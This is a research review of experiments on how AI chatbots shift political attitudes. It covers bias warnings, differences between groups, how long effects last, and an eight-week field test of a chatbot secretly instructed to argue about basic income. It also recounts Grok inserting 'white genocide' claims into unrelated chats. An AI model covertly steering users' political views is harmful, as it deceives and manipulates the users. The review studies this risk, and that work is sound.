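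The general statements would still belong in the survey. If a chatbot argued for letting the disliked group march, and support for the march rose while agreement with the right to peaceful assembly did not change, people would have applied a principle they already held. Researchers could look for a change in the principle itself by having the chatbot discuss only some of the cases. If people changed their views on asylum or detention after a conversation about the march, that would be better evidence of a changed principle than any change in their views on the march.

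## Who is moved, and does knowing the AI's leaning protect them?

Telling people that a chatbot is biased, or that it may try to persuade them, makes a conversation with it less persuasive but doesn't stop it from changing their views. In two large sets of tests, these warnings reduced the persuasive effect by about a quarter to a half. The evidence on whose views change most is much weaker, because most of the experiments were too small to compare groups reliably.

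### Why differences between people are hard to establish

An average effect of half a point could hide an effect of 0.7 points among Democrats and 0.3 among Republicans. To find out, researchers estimate the effect in each group and subtract:

difference = (effect among Democrats) − (effect among Republicans)

This difference is estimated much less precisely than the average effect. If the two groups are the same size, each group's effect is estimated from half the sample, which multiplies its standard error by √2. Subtracting one effect from the other multiplies it by √2 again. In the imaginary abortion experiment with 1,000 people, the average effect had a standard error of 0.14 points after adjusting for first answers. The difference between the parties would have a standard error of 0.28 and a margin of error of about 0.55. The experiment would usually fail to detect a true difference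 of 0.4 points, and it would need 4,000 people to bring the standard error of the difference down to 0.14.

Small samples also produce differences that aren't real. A researcher who checks ten unrelated traits, none of which matters, has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. Another common mistake is to conclude that two groups differ because the effect is significant in one but not the other, when the two estimates may be nearly the same.

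The large experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* leaves open whether people who trust a platform are easier to persuade. The hidden chatbot moved people who already trusted the platform by 0.060 standard deviations and the rest by 0.021, but chance alone would produce a gap this large 38% of the time. On basic income, the hidden chatbot moved opponents more than supporters (0.057 against 0.022), while the openly persuasive conversation moved supporters more (0.42 against 0.22). Neither result alone is enough to conclude that one side is more open-minded.

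### A chatbot described as favouring the other party

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether people resist a chatbot they think is against their party. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a US citizen. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then argued for the economists' view over three exchanges.

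Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. The control group saw a blank screen. A second group read that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts, but not towards which side. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, so Republicans read about progressive websites and Democrats about conservative ones. The fourth group read the same text and also learned about political donations by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, beside a photograph of him with Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

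Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale in the control group, 0.93 among people who saw the milder partisan message and 0.86 among those who saw the stronger one. The milder message therefore cut persuasion by 23% and the stronger one by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%). In the control group, 34.4% of people gave up the belief entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the stronger message. Both partisan messages reduced persuasion more than the general notice did.

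The 28% may be an underestimate. Only people who had expressed at least moderate agreement with a belief could discuss it, so part of the fall in every group is probably regression to the mean. If regression accounted for 0.2 points in each group, the chatbot's own effect would have shrunk from 1.00 to 0.66, or by 34%.

People stayed engaged after seeing the messages. Those who saw the strongest message wrote more, and a second AI model that compared pairs of transcripts rated them as more argumentative but not clearly more dismissive. But they were resisting arguments that most economists accept, from a chatbot instructed to be truthful. A warning of this kind can protect people from a slanted chatbot, but it can also keep them from correcting a mistaken belief.

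### Warnings about persuasion, and lessons in how AI works

Orchinik and Rand tested a warning that language models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning did not name a party. In their first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing with GPT-4.1, and the warning reduced the shift in attitudes by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The same warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, though the interval just included zero, and a version that also disclosed which side the chatbot would take reduced it by 3.5 points.

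Knowing which side the chatbot favored gave people no detectable protection beyond knowing that it might favor one. A modest benefit is still possible, because each estimate has a margin of error of more than three points.

Across both studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that a warning reduced the shift in people's views by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). Their pooled estimate in points is a reduction of 2.1, only a quarter of the 8.4-point shift without a warning. The two calculations average over studies and topics in different ways, so the 48% figure is less certain than its interval suggests. Trust in generative AI as a whole did not fall detectably.

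Oddly, a general warning worked here, even though DiGiuseppe and Robison's general notice did less than their partisan messages. The wording might explain the difference. DiGiuseppe and Robison described bias as a flaw that developers try to fix, whereas Orchinik and Rand warned that a model can have a motive. People may resist a model more when they suspect a motive than when they suspect a flaw, but neither experiment compared the two wordings. Warnings failed in the experiments with slanted writing assistants, so they may protect people only in conversations.

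Teaching people how language models work is a slower approach. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) had 274 Americans either watch a video on the history of AI or play the part of a language model in training, predicting words and choosing between answers. A chatbot then asked them to give to charity, tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, or steered them towards a "featured" hotel. The role-play cut the odds of being persuaded by 42%, so if half of the video group had been persuaded, about 37% of the role-play group would have been. Because the sample was small, the true cut in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 66%. None of the three tasks was political.

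### An American or a Chinese label

People might also discount a chatbot from a rival country. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues labelled the same model American or Chinese. Participants read an introduction to "DiscoveryAI" or "ZhengheAI", then debated whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security, or whether social media makes people stupid.

Before the conversation, people who read that the model was Chinese trusted its good intentions less (by 0.26 standard deviations) but trusted its competence just as much. Overall, participants moved 10.4 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's side, with no detectable difference between the labels.

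Liu and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out a difference larger than a chosen size. It ruled out differences of 0.28 standard deviations or more. Based on the paper's other figures, that is about 5 points, or half the average shift. A 28% cut, like the one that followed the strongest partisan message, would be only about 3 points here, which the test doesn't rule out. The label had little or no effect on persuasion in this experiment, but the effect could still be large enough to matter.

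The introduction also praised the model as the forefront of American or Chinese research and gave no hint of bias or propaganda. An origin label and an accusation of bias are different treatments, so this result doesn't conflict with DiGiuseppe and Robison's.

### Separating the chatbot's party from its position

Outside experiments, Democrats and Republicans who meet usually disagree, so it is hard to know whether they are reacting to each other's party or position. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* separated the two by varying a chatbot's party and its position independently. The 1,983 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, each began by choosing an issue and describing their own position on it.

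The main outcome was how much warmer people felt towards their own party than towards the other, on scales from 0 to 100. The gap averaged 47.5 points at the start. The comparison group talked with a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them. Relative to that group, the gap shrank by 5.3 points among people whose chatbot was from the other party but agreed with them, and by 3.1 points among those whose chatbot was from their own party but disagreed with them. The second reduction was mostly due to people feeling colder towards their own party.

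A disagreeing chatbot from the other party also narrowed the gap, by 3.0 points, but this effect disappeared when the researchers counted only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance.

People's positions did not become detectably more or less extreme in any group. This differs from the persuasion experiments, perhaps because people here had chosen an issue they cared about and rated a statement of their own views. They may have had firmer opinions than people asked about a policy a researcher picked.

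At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants answered again, and only one difference remained. People who had met a dissenter from their own party still saw that party as 3.9 points further from them on the issue.

### Do people move away from a chatbot that opposes their values?

A chatbot that clashes with someone's values might push them further from its position, which psychologists call a backfire effect. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happened to a third of conservatives and more than half of liberals when a chatbot argued against their side.

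In one study, 336 Americans said how US defence spending should change, on a scale from 1 (cut it substantially) to 8 (raise it substantially), before and after talking with a chatbot. One version argued for cuts, one for increases, and one stayed neutral. A fairer test, which the paper's counts allow, is whether more people moved against a persuasive chatbot's argument than moved in the same direction after a neutral conversation.

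| | Rating fell | No change | Rating rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 conservatives, chatbot arguing for cuts | 8 | 15 | 12 |
| 35 conservatives, neutral chatbot | 6 | 20 | 9 |
| 62 liberals, chatbot arguing for increases | 7 | 32 | 23 |
| 68 liberals, neutral chatbot | 9 | 50 | 9 |

Among conservatives, 12 moved away from the position of the chatbot that favored cuts, while 9 moved in the same direction with the neutral chatbot. A gap of three people would occur by chance about 40% of the time. The paper's account of those 12 is also hard to follow, because it describes eight of them as choosing lower spending, which is the direction the chatbot favored.

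The liberals' answers suggest the opposite. About 37% of them moved towards the position of the chatbot that supported more spending, compared with 13% who moved that way after the neutral one, and slightly fewer moved away. The "more than half" who supposedly reacted against the chatbot are the 32 whose ratings stayed the same, which means they didn't move away from its position. Some argued fiercely with it, and some may have already been at the bottom of the scale.

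It is also doubtful that the experiment tested a clash of values. Both persuasive chatbots were prompted to appeal to fiscal conservatism, so conservatives who heard the case for cuts heard an argument aimed at a conservative value. The analysis is missing 178 of the 514 people recruited, including anyone who stopped before six exchanges. The missing participants may include those who disliked the chatbot most.

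Larger experiments find that people move towards a chatbot that opposes them.

| | People compared | Measure | Comparison | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion*, open conversation | 1,406 | Three questions on basic income | Chat about autumn | 0.36 SD towards the chatbot |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison, strongest message | About a quarter of 2,144 | Agreement from 0 to 4 | Earlier answer only | 0.86 points towards the chatbot |
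| Liu and colleagues | 403 | Six steps from 0 to 100 | Earlier answer only | 10.4 points towards the chatbot |

The first row is the best evidence because it is the only comparison with a control group. DiGiuseppe and Robison's result is still notable, since their participants had just read that the chatbot was biased against their party, which should have made a backlash more likely. Zhu and colleagues report that people who heard opposing arguments from an AI also came to see those who disagreed with them more favourably.

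These averages make it unlikely that many people react against a chatbot, though some may. The defence experiment also provides little evidence of such a backlash.

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a much smaller study and deserves only a little weight. In it, 83 students discussed whether economic growth helps protect the environment. Of the students who talked to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, 16 of 27 changed their stance, compared with 9 of 29 whose chatbot gave both sides and 9 of 27 whose chatbot always agreed. The difference between the first two groups is barely statistically significant, and wouldn't be if one fewer student in the first group had changed stance. The first and third groups don't differ significantly.

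Song and colleagues counted any change in stance, including one from "agree" to "not sure". Their measure probably counts a lot of ordinary wavering, since a third of people changed their stance after talking with a chatbot that only agreed with them.

### Which differences recur

Starting opinion is the most consistent difference between people who moved more and people who moved less. People who disagreed with the chatbot's side moved further in the British persuasion experiments and in the feminism experiment by Frantzi and colleagues, though they also had more room to move. In the open conversation about basic income, people with stronger starting views, meaning those further from the midpoint, moved less, if anything, although that result depended on the method of analysis.

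The effects don't differ consistently by party. The partisan messages about ChatGPT worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans, and the slanted chatbots that Fisher and colleagues tested moved people in both parties. In the party-identity experiment, a dissenter from one's own side had a significant effect only among Democrats. *Artificial Ideologies*, a conference abstract, reports that an AI's message against a zoning measure moved liberals and not conservatives. Both of these findings rest on an effect that is clear in one group and unclear in the other. Even if the groups do differ, the topic and the side the AI took could explain the difference as well as party could.

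There is limited evidence that knowing about AI protects people from its influence. Fisher and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI were somewhat less influenced, but that recognising the chatbot's bias helped little. Fan and colleagues found that their tutorial helped, but that prior expertise didn't predict who gave in. Their study dealt with money and hotels rather than politics, so the two results don't really conflict.

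Trust in AI does not reliably predict whose attitudes will change. Orchinik and Rand cite earlier experiments in which people who distrusted AI were less persuaded by it. But trust did not reliably change the effect of the partisan messages, nor did it make a reliable difference in the basic income experiment or Fan and colleagues' study. Song and colleagues' participants trusted the disagreeing chatbot least and changed their stance most often after using it.

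There is better evidence that believing the chatbot is against their own side protects people, because DiGiuseppe and Robison randomly assigned who was led to believe this. People are less likely to form that belief on their own when they share the chatbot's politics. In the first of two experiments in *Artificial Ideologies*, 483 participants judged an AI that matched their own views to be more objective than a neutral one.

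## Do the shifts last, and do they happen in everyday use?

After a single conversation with a chatbot, people usually keep part of the change in their views for a few weeks. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the experiment with moral dilemmas, more than half of the change remained after two weeks. There is little evidence about longer periods, and most of it suggests small effects.

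Everyday use may be different, because all of those people had agreed to discuss a topic that a researcher chose. When Americans used a chatbot for their own purposes for eight weeks, secretly instructing it to argue with them about one policy hardly changed their views on that policy.

### A month after a conversation about Ukraine

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could move people's views on the war in Ukraine towards the middle of a scale. In December 2024, 811 Americans rated what the next US government should do about the war, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). Walter excluded anyone who chose the midpoint, which meant keeping support at its current level. About half of the rest then talked for up to six minutes with a chatbot that argued for the midpoint. The others discussed Ukraine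 with a chatbot that tried not to change their opinion.

Afterwards, 33% of the first group had moved closer to the midpoint, compared with 9% of the second. The average distance from the midpoint fell by 0.39 points more in the first group (95% interval about 0.26 to 0.52). The paper's headline figure, a 20-percentage-point reduction in polarization, is probably the same drop expressed as a share of the starting distance. The comparison chatbot also had instructions to make people more confident in their existing view, so part of the difference may come from that chatbot keeping people from moving toward the midpoint.

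A month later, Walter invited the same people to what looked like an unrelated survey, with a different researcher's name, a new layout and filler questions. About 70% took part, and the two groups still differed significantly, though the effect could have shrunk a lot and still been significant. The disguise makes this result more convincing than most follow-ups, because people who don't connect the two surveys have no reason to please the researcher behind the first one.

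In the second experiment, in August 2025, 838 participants rated how far they agreed that the country should let in fewer immigrants each year. They then talked with GPT-4o, talked with a human who could earn $1 for moving them towards the middle, or read a list of the same arguments. People moved towards the middle after talking with the AI and after reading the list. The movement after the human conversation was smaller and could have been due to chance, though the three groups didn't differ detectably.

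This experiment had no control group that received no persuasion. Everyone had started away from the midpoint, so regression to the mean would produce some movement toward the middle. The human persuaders, whom nobody had asked to change their minds, also ended 0.12 points closer to the middle, although arguing for moderation may have moved them too. Walter did no follow-up on immigration, so the best evidence on how long such a shift lasts is the result on immigrants' college costs from Chen and colleagues, where 57% of the effect remained after five weeks.

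In the AI conversations about immigration, each extra argument was associated with 0.10 points less movement towards the middle. That seems to conflict with the British finding that chatbots persuade by supplying more information. But people who aren't convinced keep objecting, which prompts more arguments, so the extra arguments could be a result of their resistance rather than its cause.

### Eighteen weeks after a conversation about kidneys

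Sheen (2025) followed people for longer in *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo in Canada. An initial sample of 632 Americans rated their support for legalizing kidney sales from 1 (completely against) to 9 (completely for). Most of them then had a short exchange with GPT-3.5, which argued for legalization by appealing to the general good, individual rights or emotion, or by telling a story. The control group wrote a paragraph about their own view.

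| Time since the conversation | People who answered | Effect compared with control, in SD | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few minutes | 632 | 0.42 | Under 0.1% |
| 1 week | 499 | 0.26 | 1.4% |
| 7 weeks | 449 | 0.14 | 20% |
| 18 weeks | 350 | 0.13 | 15% |

(The figures in the last row don't quite agree with each other. The test result implies an effect of about 0.18.)

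Sheen concludes that the change lasted eighteen weeks. People who had used the chatbot were then 0.32 points more favourable than at the start, a significant rise, while the control group hadn't changed detectably. The difference between the two groups is the better test, and it was no longer significant at seven weeks or at eighteen.

The effect may not have disappeared, however. At eighteen weeks the gap between the groups was 0.36 points, with a margin of error of about half a point, so the data are consistent with no effect or with one larger than the immediate shift. The thesis also reports that only stories still worked after seven weeks. But stories only just reached the usual threshold for significance, and although the other styles fell short of it, the styles didn't differ reliably from one another.

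In a second study, 867 people discussed kidney sales or free trade with GPT-4o. The effect fell from 0.36 to 0.13 standard deviations within a week, and the remaining effect could be due to chance.

### How dropout and repeated questions distort the result

Almost half of the people in Sheen's first study were missing by the last survey, which could make the shift look more lasting than it was. Suppose a chatbot moves everyone in a group by one point, and four months later half have kept the whole point and half have gone back to where they began. The true remaining effect is 0.5 points. If 80% of those who kept their new view answer the last survey, but only 40% of the others do, the average shift among respondents is 0.67 points. A control group doesn't correct this error, because the chatbot never shifted its members' views.

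Judging by the group sizes in Sheen's tests, about 61% of the control group answered at eighteen weeks, compared with 54% of the people who had talked with the chatbot. Sheen argues that dropout probably made the estimates too low, but the thesis doesn't make clear whether supporters of kidney sales were more likely to leave or to stay. Sheen is right if supporters were more likely to stay, because the remaining participants then had less room to become more supportive. If supporters were more likely to leave, the estimates may be too high.

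Walter checked whether dropout had biased the results by comparing the immediate effect among people who later returned for the follow-up with the effect in the full sample. The two were nearly identical, so it is unlikely that only the most persuadable people returned, but the comparison can't rule out that people whose views had reverted were less likely to return.

Asking the same question repeatedly may also affect the answers. People may repeat the answer they gave straight after the conversation, even if the arguments no longer convinced them by the next day. They may also remember the answer they gave before the conversation and move back towards it. Sheen asked the question five times in the first study, and Walter asked it three times. Researchers could measure the effect of asking straight after the conversation by skipping that question for a random half of the participants and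 comparing the two halves' later answers.

The most detailed record of a shift fading comes from a preliminary test in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla. In July 2026, they paid 4,423 American voters to discuss social media with a chatbot. The chatbot argued to a random half that social media is good for mental health and gave the rest a balanced account.

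| Survey | Difference between the two versions, in SD |
|---|---|
| During the test | 0.17 |
| 3 weeks later | 0.10 |
| 5 to 8 weeks later | 0.06 to 0.08 |
| 9 weeks later | 0.03 |

Both groups answered the same questions equally often and had similar response rates. Individually, most of the figures after the third week could be due to chance, but together they suggest a steady decline. One belief faded more slowly than the rest. Eight weeks later, people who had heard only the favourable case were still less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

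### A field experiment with a hidden instruction

Velez and colleagues then tested persuasion in more ordinary use with the same voters. The researchers had emailed 4.97 million people in California, Florida and South Dakota, and fewer than one in a thousand had joined. The chatbot could search the web, read files and talk aloud, much like ChatGPT. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless participants chose Claude Sonnet 5, and they could import a summary of their preferences from the chatbot they normally used. Participants spent four weeks doing small paid tasks, such as planning a trip, to get used to the chatbot before the experiment began.

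On 4 August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. For 1,422 of them, a hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue against their view of universal basic income, or for a randomly chosen side if they were neutral. The chatbot was to wait until a conversation touched on a topic such as jobs, taxes or poverty, then make its case in "one or two sentences", at most once per conversation. If there was no natural opening, it was not to raise the subject. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction.

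Everyone could earn $4 a week by having at least ten conversations about anything they liked. After eight weeks, 81% of each group answered three questions about basic income. One of the groups without the hidden instruction then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. The others chatted about autumn, and everyone answered the questions again.

| | Eight weeks with the hidden instruction | One open conversation |
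|---|---|---|
| People compared | 2,566 | 1,406 |
| Shift in attitude, in SD | 0.034 (just under 0 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in the share who support $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The brackets contain 95% intervals. In all three rows of effects, a positive number means movement towards the side the chatbot argued.

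The effect of the hidden instruction is statistically significant only because the researchers had planned to test for movement in one direction. None of their seven weekly surveys detected an effect. It is therefore uncertain whether the instruction had any effect, but fairly certain that any effect was small, since even the upper end of the interval is only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

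This can't be because the models were too weak to persuade people. In a separate test before the launch, a single persuasive conversation about basic income shifted people's views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

### Why the effect was small

Many people never saw the chatbot mention basic income. After five weeks, it had raised the subject with only a third of the people whose version had the hidden instruction. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and conversation suggestions about money and the economy to the home page. By the end, 60% had seen at least one mention. At the earlier pace, reaching that many people would have taken another 11 weeks.

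Even when the chatbot mentioned the topic, it sometimes hedged instead of arguing its assigned side. By the time the final survey opened, it had argued that side at least once with only 44% of the group.

These figures make it possible to separate two effects. The 0.034 is the effect of being assigned to the chatbot with the hidden instruction, averaged over people who heard an argument and people who didn't. If the instruction could change people's views only through such an argument, the whole effect must come from those who heard one. Among people who answered the final survey, the instruction raised the share who heard an argument by 51 percentage points, so

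effect of hearing an argument = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

The 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.136. Rarity therefore accounts for a factor of two. The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the assignment, so other causes account for the remaining factor of about five.

The length of the argument is one likely cause. When the chatbot brought up basic income in ordinary use, the sentences that named it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. They also appeared in replies about something else, where people had less reason to think them over.

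Timing probably matters too. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes, but the last hidden argument could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had given the AI a chance to bring up basic income within a day of that survey, the estimated effect of hearing an argument was 0.14, twice the overall figure. These people weren't randomly selected, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the way the effect faded in the social-media test.

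Velez and colleagues also tested whether hearing more arguments had a larger effect. They used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for an argument each person would offer. The top third heard an average of 1.9 arguments and the bottom third 0.8, but the effect was no larger in the top third. This is weak evidence that repetition doesn't help, because if every argument had the same small effect, the two groups would differ by only about 0.03 standard deviations, which this experiment would usually miss.

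Another reason the effect was small is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 11% of the conversations that, according to the researchers' classifier, could have led to it. A company could tell its chatbot to bring up a topic more often, but users might notice. Even at this low rate, people were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased (by about 0.12 standard deviations) and to say it was trying to persuade them (by about 0.13), and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

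The researchers see this as a commercial cost that would discourage hidden persuasion. They may be right, but people in the hidden-instruction group sent about as many messages as everyone else and trusted the platform just as much. They were paid to use it, so the experiment can't show whether paying customers would leave.

### How often people discuss politics with a chatbot

Basic income was a more favourable topic for a persuader than immigration, gun laws or abortion. Unlike them, it connects with everyday questions about work and money, and few Americans have firm views on it.

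On the researchers' platform, everyday money and work topics appeared in 4.5% of conversations and economic problems in 1.8%. Immigration appeared in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. At those rates, a person who has ten conversations a week would bring up immigration about once every eight months and abortion about once every five years. These are averages, and a few people probably account for many of the conversations. Velez and colleagues give no figure for gun policy, but they expected it to come up less often than basic income because it has fewer links with everyday subjects.

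Politics as a whole is more common, though estimates depend heavily on what counts as political. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) classified 250,000 conversations from a week in September. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, including schoolwork and questions about government services. Only 0.51% were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, from the newsletter Free Systems, used a narrower category and found that politics made up about half a percent of US conversations in April and May, about the same as home furnishing. Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

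The share of conversations about politics rises around elections. Free Systems estimates that holding a primary in May increased a state's share by about 20%. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day in November, about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share.

These figures cover only Claude users and count conversations rather than people, so a survey is better for finding out how many people are involved. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for election information in the autumn, mostly to learn about candidates or issues.

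Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. The field experiment supports this for a single issue, but it is less true of politics in general. At the September rate, a person who has ten conversations a week would have a broadly political one about every twelve days. The chatbot with the hidden instruction mentioned basic income less often than that.

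### When Grok raised a subject nobody had asked about

A chatbot can bring up politics even when the user hasn't. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations on unrelated subjects, such as baseball and sinus treatments.

In this case, a widely used chatbot pressed a political claim on people who hadn't asked about it, so the scenario in the field experiment is plausible. Conversations offer few openings for such claims. Grok made its claim without waiting for one, which was so conspicuous that it became news. The hidden instruction about basic income didn't attract that kind of attention, but many people never heard the argument.

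The episode isn't evidence that Grok changed anyone's view of South Africa, because nobody randomly assigned users to see the claims, and many who saw them may have found them absurd. It also tells us little about how quickly people would notice a subtler slant. Readers can easily tell that an answer about baseball shouldn't mention South Africa, but they may not notice when an answer about immigration leaves out the best argument for one side.

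### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments "likely overstate the persuasive risk" that AI poses to democracies. Their evidence is strong for the threat they tested, in which a company quietly adds an instruction about one issue. Consistent with survey experiments, a single persuasive conversation had a large effect on these same voters. But multiplying that effect by the number of chatbot users would overstate the total effect, because few of them will ever have such a conversation.

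The researchers didn't test a chatbot that leans one way across many topics, and their conclusion is harder to extend to one. Such a chatbot doesn't need to steer anyone towards politics. When a user asks about asylum or background checks, the answer is already slanted, and it can be several paragraphs long. The social-media test comes closer, because people were discussing the subject itself, and the effect there was 0.17 standard deviations, five times that of the hidden instruction. But the researchers had paid those people to bring the subject up, and the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

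The researchers expect outside auditors to detect a broad leaning more easily, because it would alter more answers. They are probably right, but detecting it may not change much. Convovo's test of voting recommendations has already found strong leanings in opposite directions in models from OpenAI and SpaceXAI.

The experiment could have produced a larger effect than real life would, because the researchers paid people to have ten conversations a week and added prompts about the economy. They also expect smaller effects on more polarized issues. Other features of the experiment could have made the effect smaller. Participants knew they might encounter persuasive material, had used the chatbot for only about four weeks before the experiment, and answered a question about basic income almost every week, which may have fixed their answers in their minds. The sample was more Democratic and more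 politically engaged than the electorate in these states.

Someone might use the same chatbot for years, far longer than the eight weeks studied. Over that time, they could hear new arguments before the effects of earlier ones had faded, and the effects could build up. The weekly surveys showed no build-up, but most people heard too few arguments for one to appear. Because the effect was so small, the researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks after the last one, so it isn't known how long either effect on basic income lasted.

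A small effect could still matter if it reached enough people. Suppose a quarter of a state's voters use the same chatbot, and a hidden instruction raises their support for a ballot measure by one percentage point. Support among all voters would rise by a quarter of a point, enough to turn a defeat with 49.8% of the vote into a narrow win.

The interval around the one-point estimate includes zero, which weakens this example. The estimate also combines the effects of arguing for and against basic income, because the chatbot argued against whatever each person believed. A company that wanted the measure to pass would gain little from people who already supported it, and only about 40% of participants opposed basic income or were neutral. The effects of rival chatbots with different leanings might also cancel out.

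The risk is probably greatest when people ask for help with a choice they know little about. Anthropic found that most election conversations were requests for information, but that requests for help weighing or making a choice were much more common in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. A slanted answer there would reach someone who had asked for help shortly before voting, so the AI would not have to raise the subject, and the effect would not have to last long to influence the vote.
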